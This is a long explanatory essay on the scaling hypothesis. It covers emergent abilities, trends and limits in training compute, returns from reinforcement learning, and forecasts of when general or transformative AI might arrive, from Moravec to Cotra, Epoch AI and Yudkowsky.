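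Radford and colleagues treated each pairing of a data set and a goal as one training example in learning to do tasks. The most ambitious multitask projects they knew of had 10 and 17 such pairings. Networks usually need hundreds or thousands of examples before they generalise, so ten tasks could hardly teach a network to do tasks in general. Designing thousands by hand would take too long, but the web already contains examples of tasks, because people explain, translate, summarise and answer one another all the time. Radford and colleagues cited the decathlon as proof that one network could work out a task from its description, and argued that a language model could learn to do the same without labels showing which words were the answer.

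Text also removes the problem that PopArt had to correct, because the loss on every task is measured in the same units, bits. Raising the probability of the right token from 1% to 2% saves one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 100%. A model therefore gains as much from a slight improvement on text it predicts badly as from perfecting its predictions on text it already predicts fairly well. nost concluded that language models avoid specialising and become passable at everything as early as they can. A model still learns common kinds of text before rare ones, but no task dominates training because its rewards are larger, as Atlantis could dominate Pong.

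The breadth therefore came from human knowledge, which Sutton considers the weakness of language models. The people who wrote the text had already solved the tasks and recorded the solutions in a single format, but nobody had done this for 57 Atari games. Studying chess, Go, speech and vision would not have revealed this.

### The same change in mathematics

This history repeated itself at the International Mathematical Olympiad in a single year. In July 2024 DeepMind entered two specialised systems, AlphaProof for algebra and number theory and AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry. They solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

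In July 2025 a version of Google's general model Gemini, with a mode named Deep Think, solved five of the six problems and scored 35, which earned a gold medal. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit. An experimental OpenAI model got the same score from graders OpenAI had chosen. Alexander Wei of OpenAI said the company had achieved this "not via narrow, task-specific methodology".

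Google's model was less of a pure generalist than its score suggests, because Google had given it a collection of good solutions to mathematical problems and some general advice on how to approach the Olympiad. Both companies also relied on reinforcement learning, so these results don't show what text prediction could do alone. But the general models overtook systems that DeepMind had designed for mathematics, which is the reverse of what the argument from narrowness implied.

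### Grading the predictions

Sutton wrote in March 2019 that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". This forecast has held up well, but it was about methods, not multitask systems. The essay does not mention language models, although GPT-2 had come out a month earlier. It ends by calling for "agents that can discover like we can" rather than systems that contain what people have discovered. Sutton does not claim to have predicted GPT-3, and he told Patel in 2025 that the success of language models surprised him because "language seemed different".

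Radford and colleagues, who included Amodei and Sutskever, made the best prediction of multitask generality. In February 2019 they speculated that a large enough language model would learn "to infer and perform the tasks demonstrated in natural language sequences" because doing so would help it predict those sequences. GPT-3 confirmed this more than a year later. However, they already had GPT-2's results, and they did not say which tasks a model would master or how large it would have to be. Sutskever's promise of "amazing things" that summer was even vaguer.

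Branwen wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* after GPT-3 appeared, and could name nobody who had predicted its abilities in numbers ("Not that I know of"). Branwen had expected a smaller GPT-3 and suspected that the gains from size were already tailing off. The essay's own forecasts, from 2020, were better. Branwen asked whether people would soon be discussing, as if it were ordinary, a model 100 times larger that took in text, video and images and used reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks such as coding, and an editor's note from October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes."

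The clearest forecast on the other side came from nost, who wrote in July 2021 that larger models "won't be 'smart' in any way that GPT-3 is not". nost expected them to be useful but "banal", and still weak at abstract reasoning. nost accepted that the loss would keep falling, that it might fall as far as the randomness of text allows, and that a perfect predictor of text would have most human abilities, but doubted that any affordable increase in size would make a model noticeably more intelligent. To nost, bigger models, from the smallest GPT-2 upwards, seemed only to make the same senseless mistakes less often.

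This forecast soon failed. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, had found that GPT-3 solved none of 164 short programming problems. GPT-4 solved 67% of them in 2023, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Somebody could defend a narrower claim about text prediction alone, because GPT-4's developers had changed more than its size and the Olympiad medals came from reinforcement learning added to training on text. But the forecast was about larger, future language models, and abstract reasoning became one of their strengths. To nost's credit, the version that appeared in November 2021 opens with a warning that its author no longer fully endorsed it.

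### Why a predictable loss did not predict abilities

Branwen could calculate the loss of a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute, but answered "I don't know" to the question of what it could do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) is about this contrast. It reports that versions of GPT-3 with up to about 6 billion parameters got fewer than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

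All these versions trained on the same amount of text, so the full model used about 13 times the compute of the 13-billion version. By Branwen's formula, that should reduce the loss by only 12%. The loss is an average over all the text the model might be given, and three-digit sums are a tiny part of that text. A 12% fall could come from better arithmetic, better knowledge of football results or thousands of tiny improvements in style, and the scaling law doesn't predict which.

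*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of such cases. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design was at fault. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and much the same design, scored well above chance.

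That case is less clear than it looks, because nost had already complained that Brown and colleagues chose a bad prompt for this test. GPT-3 may have had some of the ability all along but failed to identify the task from the prompt.

Rylan Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers kept score. Suppose an answer has four digits, the model gets each digit right with probability p, and the test gives no credit unless all four are right. Then

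score = p⁴

If p rises from 30% to 53% to 95%, the score goes from 0.8% to 8% to 81%, which is almost exactly GPT-3's record on three-digit sums. Per-digit accuracy improves at every step, but the score stays low until the last one. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden jump in arithmetic scores became a smooth rise. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. And they produced apparent jumps in ordinary image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

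Their argument explains a good deal, but it does not make the abilities easier to predict. Users often need the whole answer to be right, because a program with one wrong line may not run and a model that gets 53% of digits right is useless as a calculator. To predict the jump from p, a researcher would have to know how many steps a task needs and how fast p will rise on it, and the scaling law provides neither.

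Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. On certain tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a particular value, and then rose, even when the score gave partial credit. A small model trained long enough to reach that loss gained the ability too. Loss is therefore a better guide than size, but researchers still learn the threshold for a task only when some model crosses it.

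In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues took models too small to do a task, trained them further on varying numbers of examples of it, and recorded how large a model had to be before it succeeded. More examples let smaller models succeed, and the pattern was regular enough to estimate the size at which a model would need none. On the tests they tried, this predicted whether an ability would appear in models with up to four times as much compute. The method resembles what nost had asked for in 2021, finding out what a model can do by training it on the task instead of prompting it. Four times is still much less than the factor of 13 between the version of GPT-3 that failed at three-digit sums and the one that could usually do them.

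## Whether computation and its returns keep growing

Sutton and Branwen both assumed that somebody would be able to build a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute, though nobody could forecast what it could do. For either of them to be right, computation has to keep growing, and more of it has to keep producing better systems.

In his 2019 reply to Sutton, Brooks wrote that Moore's law was slowing and that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty. Dennard scaling, in which smaller transistors used less power, had broken down around 2006, so faster machines needed more electricity. The computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, and Brooks concluded that Sutton's advice would make AI impractical.

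### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

The price of computation kept falling anyway, at least on the chips that train neural networks. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times the 2016 launch price of its P100, after inflation, and performs about 200 times as well. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times higher, which also works out to about 49% a year over nine years. These figures use the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real workloads rarely reach.

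But Brooks was right about power. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 including its share of the power for servers and cooling.

Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth in training compute. A run's compute is

C = number of chips × speed of each chip × length of the run

and all three factors have grown, as have the budgets.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
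|---|---|---|
| Compute of frontier language models | 5× | since 2020 |
| Speed of each chip in a frontier run | 1.41× | since 2018 |
| Number of chips in a frontier run | 1.69× | since 2018 |
| Length of a frontier run | 1.53× | since 2018 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5× | since 2024 |

The first and last rows come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, and the middle rows come from Epoch AI's separate studies of training runs and chip prices. *Trends in AI* also estimates that the cost of training grows 3.5 times a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gave an earlier, lower estimate of 2.4 times a year since 2016, counting hardware, energy and staff.

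Sutton's premise was that computation gets cheaper. If a laboratory had kept its budget fixed from 2020 to 2026 while chips improved by 49% a year, its largest run would have grown about 11-fold. The largest runs actually grew about 10,000-fold, so falling prices supplied about one of the four orders of magnitude and bigger budgets about three. This fits Branwen's account better than Sutton's, since Branwen thought the main thing missing was the willingness to pay. But prices can fall for decades, while a budget that more than triples every year is soon limited by the size of the economy.

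### What the next tenfold buys

Under a power law, returns diminish even with unlimited money. In Branwen's formula for GPT-3, loss is proportional to C^(−0.048), where C is compute. Fivefold annual growth in compute would therefore cut loss by about 7% a year, while a fixed budget and chips improving by 49% a year would cut it by about 2%. The reduction in loss from one extra FLOP is proportional to C^(−1.048), so a laboratory training with ten times the compute gets about one-eleventh as much from the next FLOP.

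Better algorithms offset some of this by reducing the compute needed for a given result. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by these savings. In 2024 Epoch AI attributed about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade to scale. If better algorithms supplied the rest, and each tenfold increase in effective compute brings the same improvement, they had about the same effect as doubling training compute every year. Effective compute would then have grown nine- or tenfold a year, though this is only a rough inference.

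The price of using a model has fallen faster still. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year for frontier models. Chips account for a factor of about 1.5, and the rest must come from smaller models, better software and competition. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that much of the progress on the hardest benchmarks has come from models that cost more to run.

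### Why GPT-5 was probably a smaller run than GPT-4.5

Each whole-numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that trend. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier.

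*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, uses Meta's eight Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, stayed on this trend or slightly exceeded it. But it was a commercial disappointment. Josh You of Epoch AI told *Transformer* he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

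Post-training, meaning everything done to a model after pretraining, gave a better return on compute than more pretraining did, especially through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Until about September 2024, laboratories typically used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new post-training methods let a developer cut pretraining by a factor of ten with no loss of performance. In its example, a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million and $2 million.

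OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but according to Epoch AI, this would have taken more experiments, training problems and time than OpenAI had while Anthropic was beating it at coding. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, because experiments also use compute.

The figure of five times a year for growth in training compute describes the runs that used the most compute, and these did not always produce the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute, while growth of five times a year would have given more than fifty times. The best systems therefore improved a great deal on modest increases in training compute. Progress continued despite expectations that diminishing returns would stop it,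 but it depended on a new method.

### Ord on reinforcement learning

Toby Ord, who had called MuZero a framework for making specialists, asked in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) whether reinforcement learning could scale as pretraining had. His answer relies mainly on charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. These models can use extra compute both in training, through more reinforcement learning, and in use, by writing a longer chain of reasoning before they answer. Compute spent on running a model is called inference compute.

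OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, plotted scores on the AIME mathematics contest against the compute used for reinforcement learning and for inference. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord worked out that each covered a factor of about 100. A hundred times more inference raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. A hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, about half the gain. Ord therefore estimates that reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to go from 20% to 80%. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

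So multiplying inference by *k* gives about the same gain as multiplying reinforcement learning by *k*². Ord combines this with other researchers' estimate that 100 times more pretraining compute, one GPT-sized step, gives about the same gain as 1,000 times more inference. Matching that step would then take 1,000², or a million, times more reinforcement learning. He attributes this inefficiency to how little a model learns from a long attempt that ends in a single reward, the problem that Patel had raised with Sutton.

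Reinforcement learning was nevertheless a good deal at first, because it started from almost nothing. If it uses *r* times as much compute as pretraining, the whole training run costs

total = pretraining × (1 + r)

Ord illustrates the step from o1 to o3 as a rise in *r*, the ratio of reinforcement learning compute to pre-training compute, from 0.01 to 0.1. This increases total training compute by only 9%, whereas raising *r* from 1 to 10 multiplies the total by 5.5 for the same gain. In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that its model Grok 4 had already reached *r* = 1. Ord thought other laboratories were close behind and that after one more tenfold increase, gains would no longer come with little extra compute. A further improvement the size of a step between GPT generations would mean replacing each chip in xAI's data center with five new data centers of the same size, then using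 five years of the world's electricity.

The figure of a million is the least reliable in this analysis, because it multiplies several rough estimates and assumes OpenAI's training method stays the same. It also conflicts with Epoch AI's view, a month earlier, that tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining. By Ord's conversion, matching the gain from tripling pretraining would take 27 times as much reinforcement learning. They may disagree partly because Ord attributes most of the first reasoning models' gains to the longer chains of reasoning that the training made possible, while Epoch AI counts the whole improvement as a return to post-training.

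Unlike training, longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. In Ord's example, most of the gain from the first reasoning models required about 30 times more inference. But if the price of a given level of performance keeps falling by five to ten times a year, an answer that costs 30 times too much becomes affordable in about a year and a half to two years. Ord sees a bigger limitation, which is that extra inference gives the model more time on a problem without making it more intelligent.

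### Power, chips, text and money

In August 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, as large an increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Grok 4, the largest known run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, or about 1/400 of the 2030 estimate.

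| Limit | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | equivalent of 20–400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last row is a limit on training speed. A network's layers must run one after another, so a large enough model cannot finish training in a reasonable time, however many chips it has.

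Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit. Its estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. A later study with the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts. At the time of that study, Epoch AI put the total for all AI data centers in the United States at about 5 gigawatts.

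Construction has kept up so far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and the biggest sites were approaching a gigawatt. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If nobody builds anything bigger by then, the doubling time between those dates will have lengthened to about eleven months.

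The supply of chips may limit growth more than the 2024 study suggested. The study expected shortages of memory and of advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, both did hold back production in 2025. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023. If the largest training runs keep growing five times a year, they will need an ever larger share of the world's chips. Longer runs have made up part of the difference, but runs much longer than a year are unlikely, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. It estimates that runs are lengthening by 1.4 times a year, a rate at which a 100-day run would grow to a year in less than four years.

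Laboratories can also take chips from other uses. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so taking over the rest would give them a one-time three- to fivefold increase beyond growth in the total supply. But they also need chips to serve their customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that the number of tokens the world could serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold.

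Human text would run out sooner than the other limits suggest. Epoch AI put the text on the indexed web at about 500 trillion tokens, 30 times the largest training set known in 2024. With Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 25 trillion parameters, and the compute would be

6 × (2.5 × 10¹³) × (5 × 10¹⁴) = 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

At the fourfold annual growth of that time, laboratories would have reached this in about five years. Images and video might triple the supply of training data. Models could also write training data for other models, which Epoch AI guessed would roughly double the compute a training run needs. Self-play in Go is a precedent, since DeepMind used about 100 times more compute to generate games than to train AlphaGo Zero. Rogers's objection to synthetic text still applies wherever a computer can't check the result.

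Of the limits on growth in computation, money depends most on opinion. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on capital projects that year and still not meet demand, and Epoch AI's June newsletter projected more than $1 trillion for 2027. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train. If training costs grow 3.5 times a year, a run in 2030 would cost about $260 billion, which is conceivable for a company that expects enormous profits. A run in 2032 would cost about $3.2 trillion, roughly a tenth of today's US economy.

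Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still judged in 2025 that the trends could continue until the end of the decade. It named investors losing confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely reasons for a slowdown. The trends would be much harder to sustain after 2030, because falling prices alone would increase computation by only 1.5 times a year.

### The doubters in 2025 and 2026

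Some doubters think more compute will be available but will not be enough. Ilya Sutskever is a surprising example, because in 2019 he had promised "amazing things" from compute and data. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research, that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers." Pretraining had given companies a low-risk way to invest, he said, but the data for it was finite, and he did not believe that another 100-fold increase in scale would transform everything.

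His main reason was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about ten hours. He conceded that evolution might have prepared us for seeing and moving, but argued that mathematics and programming are too recent for that. He inferred that people have a better way of learning.

Sutskever says the term AGI caught on as a reaction to narrow AI, such as chess programs that could do nothing else. Pretraining then seemed to provide the missing generality, because more of it made a model better at almost everything. He thinks this overshot the target, since a person knows far less than such a model and relies on learning continually. If he is right, scaling answered the skeptics' complaint about breadth but did not solve the problem of learning that Sutton had raised.

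Sutskever pointed out that new ideas have needed little compute. AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom in image recognition in 2012, was trained on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that the transformer became the standard only after people had shown that it worked at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Two days after The Decoder reported on the interview in *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), it added his clarification that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to look for it.

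Fortune (2025) quoted Yann LeCun as saying that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported on 1 April, he called the industry's expectation that LLMs would reach human-level AI "complete BS". He wants to build world models, systems that learn from video, sound and other sensor data to predict the results of actions, so that they can plan. AMI Labs, which he co-founded after leaving Meta, has raised more than $1 billion to build them.

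French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports LeCun's argument that language models can pass the bar exam and write code but are essentially useless on signals from industrial sensors, and that we still have no fully self-driving cars or household robots. His description of the gap is fair and resembles Brooks's old complaint about Frisbees. But LeCun's alternative also learns from huge amounts of data, so he is objecting to text prediction, not to general methods.

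The wider field was also skeptical. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, 67% of them academics, for its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder, about 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered all current approaches, not only language models, but it is hard to know which newer methods the respondents would have counted among them. When the report came out in March 2025, reasoning models were six months old, and someone who expected pretraining to fall short might have seen reinforcement learning as the new idea that was needed.

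### The capability trend to late 2026

The doubters' arguments carry less weight because progress has not slowed. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 update, the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without such reasoning improved by 6 points a year. The best score was still rising at the same rate a year after Ord announced the end of cheap reinforcement learning.

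The rise agrees with Sutskever's clarification, since he expected scores to keep rising. It counts against the stronger claim that scaling had stopped working, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from larger runs and how much from better methods or more expensive answers. It also doesn't test LeCun's forecast, because models could gain 14 points a year for a decade on benchmarks that don't measure what he thinks is missing.

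The index's straight-line rise is also consistent with diminishing returns, because compute is growing exponentially and each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. The compute used in the largest training runs is growing fivefold a year, while chip sales are growing 2.5-fold. If compute were the only cause of the rise, and growth in the largest runs slowed to the rate of chip sales, the index would rise by about 8 points a year instead of 14.

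## From computation to dates: what scaling implied for risk timelines

If the strong version of the scaling hypothesis is right, researchers can build general AI with a large enough training run and no new ideas. General AI would then arrive in the year somebody can afford that run, which a forecaster can calculate from three numbers: the effective compute *E* of the largest run today, the amount *R* that general AI requires, and the factor *g* by which effective compute grows each year.

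years to wait = log(R / E) / log(g)

Suppose *R* is a million times *E*. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms also make each unit of compute three times as effective every year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a blog post that grades earlier forecasts. Multiplying the two rates gives a *g* of 15, which closes the gap in 5.1 years.

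If budgets and run lengths stopped growing, only cheaper chips would add compute. At the 49% a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, *g* would be about 4.5 and the wait 9.2 years. If chips improved by only 30% a year, the wait would be ten years. Both figures assume that algorithms keep improving at the same pace, but researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also use compute. If algorithms stopped improving too, the wait would be about 35 years at the 49% rate.

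Forecasters can measure *E* and *g* at least roughly, but they have had to estimate *R* indirectly because nobody has built the system in question.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used the human brain as a benchmark for computer hardware. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robots already did a similar job.

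1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.
4. Such machines will make economic sense when they cost about $1,000, which the trend in prices puts in the 2020s.

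Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, whose chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at about one thirtieth efficiency, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But Moravec gave no independent reason for that fraction, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

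The paper also contains an early version of the bitter lesson. Moravec observed that on computers running a million instructions a second, the best vision programs were crafted by hand, while at a hundred times that speed, learning programs set the parameters better than "the overburdened programmers" could. He had disagreed with his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, about the importance of computing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that McCarthy thought existing computers were already fast enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. Brooks and Sutton still had much the same disagreement in 2019.

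In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) similarly compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the trend in hardware, and made the case that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century.

An earlier forecast had already shown the weakness of this method. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that a supercomputer capable of 10¹³ operations a second would exist by about 2010, and strong AI along with it. The supercomputer arrived in 2008, as the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), but general AI did not.

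Moravec's calculation left out training. He counted the computation needed to run a mind, but a neural network typically needs vastly more than that to learn. Although he foresaw that factories would train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times more powerful than the robots' own, he didn't account for this in his predicted date.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra tried to fill that gap in a 2020 report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. In her main method, training compute is a product of three factors:

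training compute = F × H × n

Here F is the computation a brain does each second and n is the number of updates a network of that size needs during training. H, the horizon, is how many seconds of experience the network must process before it gets useful feedback. A network that predicts the next word has a horizon of about a second. A network that had to learn to run a company by running companies could have a horizon of years.

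Yudkowsky's essay attributes to the report figures of about 10¹⁶ FLOP a second for F and 10¹³ updates for n. With those values, which simplify a calculation that used a wide spread of estimates, the horizon makes an enormous difference:

| Horizon | Training compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 | Year reached from 2020, at 3.6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10²⁹ | 5.5 | 2030 |
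| 1 hour | 4 × 10³² | 9 | 2036 |
| 1 year | 3 × 10³⁶ | 13 | 2043 |

The last column uses Cotra's expected growth in effective compute. She also thought spending would eventually level off, which pushed the later dates back further.

Cotra added other biological quantities, or anchors, to this. A low anchor was the computation a person's brain does while growing up. The highest was all the computation nervous systems did over the course of evolution, more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP, nearly all of it in nematode worms. She weighted and combined the anchors to get a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports.

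Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, thought it more likely that training with short horizons would be enough, and had found progress surprisingly fast. Her median had moved more than a decade earlier between 2020, the year GPT-3 was published, and 2022.

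### Epoch AI's direct approach

In 2023 Epoch AI proposed estimating *R* without using the brain as a reference. Its method used the scaling laws to estimate how much compute a model would need before nobody could tell its writing from a person's.

Imagine a perfect judge who reads a text one token at a time and keeps track of the odds that a person wrote it. If a person did, each token shifts the odds by an amount that depends on the model's surplus loss, which is how far its loss lies above the floor set by the randomness of human writing:

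tokens needed = ln(odds required) / surplus loss per token

The judge needs ln(100), or 4.6 nats of evidence, to reach odds of 100 to 1. If the surplus is 0.1 nats per token, that takes 46 tokens. For the judge to need 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a scientific paper, the surplus has to fall to 0.00046 nats per token, which is 217 times smaller.

The compute required depends on the slope of the scaling law. If each tenfold increase in compute halved the surplus, the model would need nearly 8 more orders of magnitude of compute, but if it cut the surplus by only a third, the model would need about 13. A small difference in the fitted slope therefore matters about as much as the choice between Cotra's horizons.

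Epoch AI treated its answer as an upper bound because real judges are much worse than the perfect one, and a system might do a scientist's work even if its writing could be distinguished from a scientist's. A model that writes indistinguishable papers would also have to do the research in them, so the approach has the same gap as Branwen's pretraining argument, which is that laboratories may never reach a low enough loss.

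### Why one hypothesis gave dates decades apart

Everyone in this debate who used the formula accepted something like the scaling hypothesis. They disagreed about *R* and *g*, and the formula is sensitive to both.

| Growth in effective compute | 6 orders of magnitude | 9 orders | 12 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15× a year (5× compute, 3× algorithms) | 5 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| 10.7× a year (Epoch AI's figures, as Astral Codex Ten gives them) | 6 | 9 | 12 |
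| 4.5× a year (fixed budgets) | 9 | 14 | 18 |
| 3.6× a year (Cotra's assumption) | 11 | 16 | 22 |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, asked in a 2021 blog post what researchers could build with a trillion times more compute than the largest runs of 2020 used. He thought it would very probably be enough, which put most of his estimates for *R* in the table's range. In *AI Timelines*, a later written discussion with Cotra and Ege Erdil, Kokotajlo said his estimate of the compute required was a few orders of magnitude below hers. He put less weight on the comparison with the brain and expected a lot of training on short tasks plus a little on long ones to work.

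Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, popularized the argument in 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He counted about half an order of magnitude a year from compute and the same from algorithms, and called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. He compared the coming increase with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and asked what another step of that size would bring, rather than estimating *R* from biology.

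A slowdown in the growth of computation widens the range of plausible dates. If fast growth lasts only until about 2030, any gap between available and required computation that remains then will close more slowly, because progress will depend on cheaper chips and better algorithms. Cotra's 2022 forecast follows this pattern, with the probability of transformative AI rising by more than 3 percentage points a year during the 2030s and by only about 1 point a year during the 2040s.

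### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought that all these calculations estimated the wrong thing. The date depends on how much hardware exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the hardware. The brain shows how much computation evolution's design uses, but human engineers won't use that design.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that general AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that chips and neurons use energy in completely different ways. They also use computation in different ways, and Yudkowsky argued that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

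Yudkowsky's historical argument is stronger. Before deep learning, researchers had no standard way to turn more computation into better results. He gives the example of the team that led the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, in 2007. Its entry averaged 107 separate models because training a single larger one would not have helped. Even with a good chart of chip prices, no forecaster could have calculated a date for general AI that year, because there was no method to run on the chips. Cotra's model did allow for progress in algorithms, by assuming that the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that, at such a rate, someone with the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo by using 8 to 16 times as much compute, which he thought was clearly false.

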